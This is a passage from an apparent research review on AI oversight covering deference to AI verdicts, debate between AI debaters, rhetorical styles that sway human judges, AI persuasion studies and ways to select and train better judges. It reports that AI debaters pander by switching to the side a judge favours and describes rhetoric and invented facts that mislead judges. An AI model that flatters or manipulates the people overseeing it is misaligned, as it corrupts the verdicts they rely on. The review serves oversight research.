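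One possible remedy is to have people commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge whether the defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. Within each case, seven witness statements all pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

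Half the participants gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's rating. The others saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first chose the rating that fitted the evidence, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's rating first. But in the other two cases, where the AI was right, only 35% of those who judged first gave the correct rating both times, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

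The benefit of judging first mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's wrong rating. Before seeing it, 66% of those who judged first chose the correct rating, but only 43% did so when then asked to confirm or change the AI's rating. Among those who saw the AI's rating first, 34% chose the correct rating at this step, which was not significantly different.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating. Most of those swayed from the evidence chose "medium", which the researchers counted as incorrect. That may have been a sensible compromise, because nobody had told participants how accurate the AI was and it had agreed with the witnesses twice before.

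A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100 for people's own verdicts. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses in these cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who had already seen the AI's rating put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. In the cases where the AI was right, judging first made no clear difference, so its disadvantage in the original experiment may have come from that experiment's coarse scale or from chance.

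When people could confirm or change the AI's rating, the two groups again did about equally well. Only 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were correct in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the AI's errors undid the advantage of judging first. The experiment's evidence for this is indirect, because people gave their own verdicts on a 100-point scale but corrected the AI's on a three-point scale.

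A developer could therefore get more out of people's independent verdicts by recording them before the AI's answer appears and not allowing revisions. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and sending disagreements to another person or a committee. This costs more, and it works only for questions that people can judge without the AI's help.

Evidence from real courts is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite figures from Catalonia, where officials disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk do. This could reflect automation bias, but the tool might also be right about the many prisoners it rates as low-risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that the available evidence does not suggest that court judges rely too much on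 such tools, but describes the research as in its infancy.

Deference can also be selective. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. An average rate of deference would not show that people defer more when the algorithm's rating matches their prejudices.

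### When is it rational to defer?

A judge who can't check an answer, but knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, should accept the AI's answer unless their own evidence against it is stronger than 3 to 1. If the judge has independent reasons that would by themselves make the other answer 70% likely, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, the AI's answer is still more likely to be right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the judge needs evidence stronger than 19 to 1 to overrule it.

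But a rational verdict can still be useless for oversight. A judge who always approves the AI's answer, as in the imagined OpenTrust protocol, rewards its mistakes as much as its successes. The AI's track record may also be a poor predictor of its performance in the cases that matter most, such as new kinds of task or questions where the system could gain by misleading people.

An early success in scalable oversight may have relied on people deferring sensibly to the AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and others were about long passages that people had limited time to read. On both sets, participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they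 had done unaided. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with the models then available.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people in this experiment answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Their evidence is that, on the exam questions, wrong answers tended to follow longer conversations. People who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot, longer conversations might have led to better answers.

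This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so cross-examination could have helped people who would otherwise have done even worse. Conversation length made no significant difference on the reading questions, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not account for the gain on those questions.

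If they are right about the exam questions, the advantage will shrink as models improve. A judge who answers only when certain, and otherwise defers, beats the AI by the share of questions that the judge knows and the AI gets wrong. The judge in the earlier example knew one answer in five. That judge's advantage is 5 percentage points if the AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, but 1 point if it is right 95% of the time. If the AI knows everything the judge knows, the advantage is zero.

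Recent measurements suggest this overlap in knowledge is already large. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used verdicts from over 420 people and found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Combining their answers according to confidence improved on the AI by just 0.4 points, because nobody could reliably tell which items those were.

### Does the protocol beat plain deference?

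Whether a protocol beats plain deference depends on how judges treat the AI's right and wrong answers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that judges correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that they spoil by overruling them. Then

accuracy with the protocol = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The protocol beats deference only if judges correct more of the AI's answers than they spoil by changing right to wrong. This requires (1 − *a*)*c* to be greater than *as*, where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its mistakes that judges correct, and *s* is the share of its right answers that they spoil. Suppose judges correct 40% of the mistakes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the protocol beats deference as long as judges spoil no more than about 13% of its right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 2%.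 In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, judges corrected about 38% of the mistakes and spoiled about 18% of the right answers.

Comparing judges' scores with their unaided scores is a much easier test, and judges can pass it by deferring to the AI, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Working alone, a judge gets 65 of those 90 right, along with 5 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 70. With the AI's help, the judge gets 87 of the 90 right but only 1 of the 10. The total rises to 88, which is still below the AI's score.

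*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 416 raters. With the kinds of assistance tested, raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy separately for the questions the AI gets wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did. That requires a large test, because an AI that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten mistakes in 200 questions.

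In a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when people were worse, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Using an AI judge would not necessarily avoid the problem, since *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

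Human judges can improve on an AI's accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers sent the questions on which the AI was least confident to people, who saw the evidence it had gathered but not its reasoning or verdict. This helped because people were more accurate than the AI on those questions. The researchers call this kind of advantage a moving target, because people may outperform a better model on fewer questions or different ones.

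## Can rhetoric sway a judge even when the other side can reply?

Debate rests on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. For a lie to fail, the opponent has to find its flaw and the judge has to give that flaw enough weight. A debater can distort the judge's weighing by changing how an argument sounds, without changing any of its facts.

### Four styles of argument

Liu and colleagues tested this with their detective stories. For each story, two AI debaters first produced a plain debate of six turns, in which each side described the case, accused its suspect and then rebutted the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's facts differently but could not invent any. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

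- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts that the side presented at the start;
- verbosity, which uses more words than necessary and adds one more supporting reason;
- fallacy, which relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon, which uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing of substance.

They did this sometimes for the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes for the side accusing an innocent suspect.

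| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker's case restyled | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker's case restyled | 149 | 49.7% |

The last two rows differ by 17.2 percentage points. Half of that, 8.6 points, is the average gain to whichever side used the style, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for single styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people judged each style. The experiment is decent evidence that these styles work as a group, but not that any one works better than another. The verbose version also included an extra reason, so part of its effect may not come from style.

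In the plain debates, judges already favoured the first speaker, and restyling that speaker's case brought no visible gain. The whole shift came from restyling the second speaker's case. This difference could be due to chance, because so few people judged plain debates. The true effect of restyling the first speaker's case could be anything from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 9.

Judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. Of those who read a restyled debate, 55% reported some bias in the arguments, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% identified the restyled side, and 11% identified the style. Judges who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a bias may discount the argument. However, they asked about bias after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side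 biased because they had just rejected it. Judges who identified the side found the culprit about as often as the others (52% against 51%).

Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the restyled side. In the 2026 experiment on mistaken beliefs about science and technology, by contrast, confident verdicts were more accurate than the rest. A developer who planned to train only on confident verdicts would need to check that confidence predicts accuracy on the material being judged.

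### How much weight can the result bear?

Judges were right about 51% of the time in both plain and restyled debates, roughly what they would score by guessing between the two suspects. Rhetoric could hardly lower the average, because the researchers gave it equally to both sides and because judges were already close to chance in the plain debates.

Liu and colleagues designed the task to be hard. They paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty, and judges had only the facts that the debaters presented. Six AI models that judged the four plain debates were right in 13 of 24 verdicts, which suggests that the transcripts seldom contained enough to settle the case.

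Rhetoric matters more when the evidence is balanced. In the researchers' statistical model, the style multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.44, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 59% but a 90% chance only to 93%. If the model is right, the same styles would matter much less on questions where one debater can produce decisive evidence.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the rhetoric. When the researchers restyled one side's case, they kept the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore rebutted the accusation but had no chance to point out that an argument was padded or offered a false choice. A live opponent might have reduced the effect by doing so, though nobody has tested this with these debates.

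The researchers kept a restyled debate only if it moved at least one of the six AI models towards the restyled side and moved none away, and they regenerated the others until they passed. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and typical jargon would probably have a smaller effect. Still, a debater in training would also keep whatever wins, so the filter resembles a mild version of training.

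Other features of the design could make 8.6 points an underestimate of the danger. The debaters followed instructions to write in a given style and had not been trained on human verdicts. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might learn phrasing that sways judges more than any of the four styles did.

However, only one side in each debate used the style. Developers often train a debater against a copy of itself, and both copies would learn the same tricks. If jargon helps honest and dishonest debaters equally, the gains cancel out and the verdict again depends on the evidence. But jargon might help dishonest debaters more, for instance by hiding gaps in their reasoning, and it would then favour falsehood even when both sides used it. An experimenter could test this by using the style for both sides and comparing the judges' accuracy with their accuracy in plain debates.

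Relying on physical evidence may help protect judges from being misled. Of the 242 judges who gave a usable explanation, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Most of this difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, in which marks on a carpet pointed to the culprit. In that story, judges who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time, and the others 25%. Many of the others focused on a colonel's baggy suit, whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical clues would probably help only in cases that have a good one.

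### Does it matter who speaks first?

The detective-story judges were right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than when that accuser spoke second (41%), but the stories in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder. Accuracy varied widely between stories. The culprit's accuser spoke second in both the missing-trophy and missing-briefcase stories, but among judges who explained their verdicts, 51% were right about the trophy and 29% about the briefcase.

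The AI models' verdicts are a rough check on whether the first speaker simply had the stronger case in most stories. If so, the models should have favored that side too, but in the plain debates they chose the first speaker's suspect in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. This makes it more likely that speaking order affected people's verdicts, although the models may have had the opposite order bias.

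AI judges have shown such a bias elsewhere. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate in turn before an AI judge. The judge significantly favoured the second speaker for every pair of models but one. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports the opposite for groups of AI agents that debate in sequence and settle on a majority answer. A strong model had more influence, and the group's answers were more accurate, when the strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them.

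Either speaker could plausibly have the advantage. The first can frame the case, and the second can attack a speech that the first can no longer defend. Since the judge and the format determine which speaker benefits, a developer cannot correct for the advantage by subtracting a fixed amount from one side's score.

If both debaters write at the same time, neither gets the last word, and an experimenter can show the same speeches in either order to different judges. Carro and colleagues note that speeches in a turn-based debate would stop making sense if swapped, because each one answers the speech before it. The experimenter has to generate a second debate in which the other side opens. Either way, balancing the order only turns an order bias into noise, and a judge who strongly favours the first speaker still provides little information about who is right.

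### Are AI debaters worse at arguing for what they don't hold?

In most debate experiments, the "liar" is the debater who has to defend the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues (2025) object that lying also requires believing that the claim is false. A model that would have given the wrong answer anyway may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth, and the premise of debate would then fail for a reason unrelated to the judge.

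The researchers first needed to know what position each model took before the debate. They put 300 contested questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models, asking each question five times and then in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models stayed consistent when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

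All four models won more often when they defended the position they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge often favored the same position. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued for it, and models trained on similar material probably have similar leanings. The debaters would then have won more often with their own positions even if they argued equally well for both.

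Another result counts against the premise. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without being told which model had written them or what position that model held, and it rated the arguments against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no correct answers and the study used no human judges, so it cannot show whether honest debaters would have an advantage before human judges.

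Its finding about pandering is more relevant to oversight. Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge was likely to disagree with its position, then let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favor, which they rarely did without the description. When an AI adviser chooses what to argue, as in open consultancy, the person it advises therefore has to consider whether it chose its answer because of the evidence or to please them.

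### Information and manner

The four styles mostly changed an argument's manner (tone, framing and the like) and not its information (claims about the subject, true or false). Research on AI persuasion outside debate suggests that information contributes more to persuasion than manner does.

The clearest comparison comes from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, a conversation with an AI model that argued against the theory lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. They detected no difference when they presented the conversation as a debate, told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or halved the length of its replies. The experiment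 could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so these changes may have had smaller effects. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots barred from using facts were also far less persuasive in experiments on voters in several countries.

AI now persuades better than skilled people, apparently because it provides more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The strongest human group was 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of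 a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The human debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then coached the debaters on the AI's methods and limited the AI to human speed and length, after which the two performed equally well. These limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

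Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Thirteen averages are a small basis for a firm conclusion, and the slowed AI differed in length and speed as well as in the number of claims. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that judges can be relied on to notice falsehoods unaided.

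A word limit, such as the one Khan and colleagues set for their debates, gives both debaters the same amount of text, but refuting a false claim can take more words than making one. Suppose a false claim takes 15 words to state and 45 to refute. In a 300-word speech, one debater can make 20 false claims and the other can refute only six or seven. The judge then has to decide whether the remaining claims are also false or whether the opponent had no answer to them.

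#### Does truth persuade better than falsehood?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an AI persuades people when it argues for and against conspiracy theories, with no opponent present. In the first experiment, 1,092 people each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour, and the sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. People also rated the arguments in favour as stronger, even though more than a quarter of the checkable claims in them were plainly false.

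After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and it rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended below where it had started. This is encouraging for debate, but the experimenters had told participants which side was false. An honest debater doesn't have that advantage, because both sides in a debate say that the other is wrong.

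Restricting what the AI could say also helped. In another experiment, standard GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them, so the truth had a clear advantage. But banning invented facts does not always favor the truth. The debaters arguing over the detective stories had the same restriction, and the side accusing the culprit still won only about half the time. A well-made mystery contains plenty of true facts that count against an innocent suspect, while few true facts support most conspiracy theories.

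Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, instead distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. An invented statistic looks like information but counts as manipulation under this definition. The distinction suits oversight because it depends on whether the judge can check a claim, which a protocol can influence, for example by certifying quotations.

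#### Why real-world limits don't protect judges

People seem much harder to influence in daily life than in a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for another group that had one openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a persuasive conversation.

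A debate judge has agreed to read two persuasive cases with full attention, so the larger figure is more relevant, although it concerns a political opinion and not a question of fact.

The fact that persuasion fades over time doesn't protect judges either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a developer records the verdict as soon as the debate ends, when the effect is strongest, and training on that verdict still shapes the model's behavior after the judge has forgotten the argument.

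### What courts have learned about opposing sides

Courts have relied on opposing advocates for centuries, and jurors, like the judges of AI debates, must choose between partisans who know more than they do. The best-known experiments on this arrangement concern fairness. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared adversarial procedure, in which each side presents its own case, with inquisitorial procedure, in which the court leads the inquiry. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) reports that participants thought the adversarial procedure fairer regardless of the outcome, mainly because it gave the parties more control over the evidence and arguments. AI debaters have no comparable claim to feel fairly treated, and a finding about perceived fairness gives no reason to expect accurate verdicts from debate.

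In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind reported that people who had come to expect a particular verdict were less influenced by that expectation when two opposing advocates presented the evidence. But a year later they reported that advocates with the weaker case searched harder for helpful facts, so the decision-maker saw evidence that was more balanced than the facts as a whole. AI debates may create the same distortion by giving each side equal space. If nine facts favour one answer and three favour the other, a limit of three facts each makes the two answers look equally well supported.

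Research on expert witnesses is mixed on whether a reply helps. In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert relied on either sound or flawed research. In some versions, a second expert testified for the other side. This made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether the research was sound or flawed, even when the second expert criticised the first one's methods. In signal detection terms, the reply changed the jurors' response bias without improving their sensitivity. But in 2015, Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that cross-examination could help jurors notice that a study lacked a control group. A reply can therefore help a judge see a specific flaw, but it may only make the judge more sceptical in general. In a debate, where the judge has to choose one of two answers, a judge who doubts both sides equally is left to decide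 by prior belief.

Experts' opinions may also shift towards the side that hires them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues showed this in 2013 by paying more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence did. Debate handles this problem better than courts do, because the judge knows that the protocol assigns each debater a side. The problem remains when a person treats a single AI adviser as neutral. The models that Carro and colleagues studied shifted towards the judge's opinion instead of a client's.

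Experienced judges still make intuitive errors. For a 2007 article, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the judges had to find the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct one is 5. On average, the judges solved about 1.2 of the three puzzles. Peluso Lopes describes a large body of later research in which judges, like jurors, show hindsight bias and confirmation bias. Because the puzzles were written to mislead, they show that judges can make such errors but are weaker evidence of how often judges make them in court.

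AI debate differs from a court trial in several ways, some of which favour debate. Both debaters can be copies of the same model and so equally skilled, while in court a rich defendant can hire a better lawyer. Courts seldom find out whether a verdict was correct, but AI developers can run debates on questions with known answers. They can also swap the sides and show the same transcript to a hundred judges.

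Repeated training can spread a misleading style of argument among AI debaters before people notice it. A lawyer with a misleading trick uses it in a few dozen trials, and opponents and judges have years to get used to it. Suppose a training process copies each style of argument in proportion to how often it wins, and one style raises a debater's chance of beating an opponent who doesn't use it by 8.6 percentage points. If 1% of debaters use the style at first, about half will use it after roughly 30 rounds. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also favour whatever wins, and they can run far more than 30 rounds before anyone reads the transcripts closely enough to notice.

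## Can better judges be selected, trained or combined?

Most experiments on AI debate have used whoever was willing to take part, sometimes after light screening. Developers could instead hire only the people who judge best, train others to judge better, or pool several verdicts on each question. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped that these methods might produce "superjudges", people so hard to mislead that an AI debater's best strategy would be to tell the truth.

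### What the forecasting tournaments found

The idea comes from research on forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran tournaments in which five university teams competed to predict world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose power in Italy before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. After the first year, they put the 60 most accurate people, roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

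The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The tournament's scores are the sum of the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a forecast of 50% on a two-outcome question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
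| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On two-outcome questions, someone who always put 56% on the outcome that happened would score 0.39, and someone who always put 69% would score 0.19. The superforecasters' lead was therefore large, though they were far from certain about most questions.

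If the superforecasters' first-year success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this did not happen in either of two years, across hundreds of questions on many topics. But the superforecasters had also moved into elite teams, and no comparable group of top performers continued to work alone, so better teamwork could have hidden some decline. The result is good evidence that forecasting skill lasts, but it probably overstates what selection alone achieves.

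Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that better forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and were more willing to look for evidence against their own beliefs. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) adds that better forecasters spent longer deliberating and saw forecasting as a skill that needs practice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and question their teammates.

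A forecaster's willingness to consider contrary evidence should also help a debate judge, who has to weigh two opposing cases. Frequent updating may matter less for judges, because a forecaster has weeks of fresh news to respond to and a judge may have only a finished transcript.

### Finding good judges without an answer key

Researchers can rank forecasters by accuracy because the outcomes eventually become known, but developers most need human judges on questions whose answers nobody learns. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or known experts. They warned that any such method of filtering judges could introduce its own bias.

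Comparison with other judges can work surprisingly well. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, start from two people who answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. If one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they should agree on this proportion of questions:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

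If the second person is right 70% of the time, a judge who is right 80% of the time will agree with that person on 62% of questions, and a judge who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. A developer can therefore identify the better judge without knowing the correct answers. With a pool of judges, the developer would calculate each judge's average agreement with the others.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real decisions with known answers. The correlation between how often a person agreed with the others and how accurate that person was came to 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists examining skin lesions, 0.84 for 90 forecasters, and 0.84 for 99 people comparing the sizes of cities. Good performers made more similar decisions than poor performers, whose mistakes varied widely.

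The method works only if the other judges are right more than half the time. If the second person in the example is right only 40% of the time, the 80% judge agrees with them on 44% of questions and the 60% judge on 48%, so the developer would pick the worse judge. In the real data, too, agreement was a sign of accuracy only on cases that the majority got right. The dangerous cases in oversight are those where an AI system has misled most of the judges, and a filter based on agreement would then discard the few who noticed. Khan and colleagues chose their 21 debate judges partly by how well the trainees agreed with one another. That was reasonable for questions about stories, where judges were usually right, but would be risky against an AI trained to persuade.

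Two other signs of ability don't require an answer key. One is how well a person predicts what the rest of the group will say. A newsletter article, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that ranking forecasters this way works almost as well as waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. This method should have the same weakness as agreement, because someone who shares a popular misconception can predict it easily. The other sign is how knowledgeable a person seems to their peers. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, evaluators read two people's descriptions of an image and picked the more knowledgeable person 65% of the time. With 12 descriptions from each person, they reached 74%, close to the 79% that the researchers estimated for someone who had seen both people's scores on half the knowledge test.

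### Does the skill carry over to other subjects?

A developer who selects judges on questions with known answers needs the judges' skill to carry over to questions without known answers. Forecasting research is encouraging on this point. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy across a wide variety of questions. Screening with such a test takes far less time than a tournament lasting months.

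Generalists can also forecast about as well as specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cautions against assuming that experts with no training in forecasting would beat large groups of practised non-experts. It cites one such group that appears to have outperformed infectious disease specialists on several COVID-19 forecasts.

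Developers may still need expert judges. A forecaster can look up the background to an election in an afternoon, but nobody can learn enough mathematics in that time to find a subtle mistake in a proof. Irving and Askell distinguish knowledge, which often doesn't transfer between domains, from the ability to evaluate arguments, which might. A judge who had that ability but lacked the relevant knowledge would depend on the debaters for the facts.

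Forecasting also differs from judging AI in two ways that could limit the analogy. Forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, and the events they predict, unlike an AI, cannot try to fool them. None of these studies tested whether superforecasters are harder for a skilled liar to mislead. An experimenter could test this by having superforecasters and ordinary participants judge the same debates in several subjects. If the people who did best on law also did best on medicine and programming, selecting better judges would look much more promising.

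### Training people to make fewer errors

The Good Judgment Project's training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Among people working alone in the first year, it lowered the average score in the middle weeks of a question from 0.40 to 0.36, where lower is better. That is a modest gain, but a good one for 45 minutes of training, and Mellers and colleagues found that trained people remained more accurate over a tournament year. Participants could reread the material at any time, so the effect may not come from the first session alone. The experiment also does not show which piece of advice helped.

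In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which they trained people to avoid biases such as confirmation bias and anchoring. Participants either watched a video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two or more months later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. The tests measured the same biases that the training had explained, so participants may have recognised what the researchers were looking for.

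Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed that objection in 2019. They gave the confirmation-bias game to 290 graduate students, some before and some after a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were related. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the inferior option in the case, which people tend to reach by looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. Course timetables determined who played first, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

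This is the most relevant training evidence for oversight, since confirmation bias plausibly explains why people who research an AI's wrong answer become more confident in it. But the students read a fixed set of facts, whereas an AI debater could adapt its arguments to the checks a trained judge had learned to make.

#### Training people to fit the algorithm

Training can also aim to make judges choose in the way RLHF assumes they do. RLHF has to assume a rule that connects what judges value to the option they pick, and the algorithm will misread their verdicts if they follow another rule. Developers usually try to improve the assumed rule, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get judges to follow it.

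Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for picking up a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose two clips start from the same square and each last three moves. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B, it drives straight towards the destination, for a total of −3.

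The most common assumption is that judges compare the points earned within each clip, known as the partial return. Clip A leads by one point, so a judge should prefer it 73% of the time. Another assumption is that judges compare each clip's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. Clip B's regret is 0. Clip A earns one more point but leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination, so its regret is 5, and a judge should prefer it less than 1% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule would draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same verdict.

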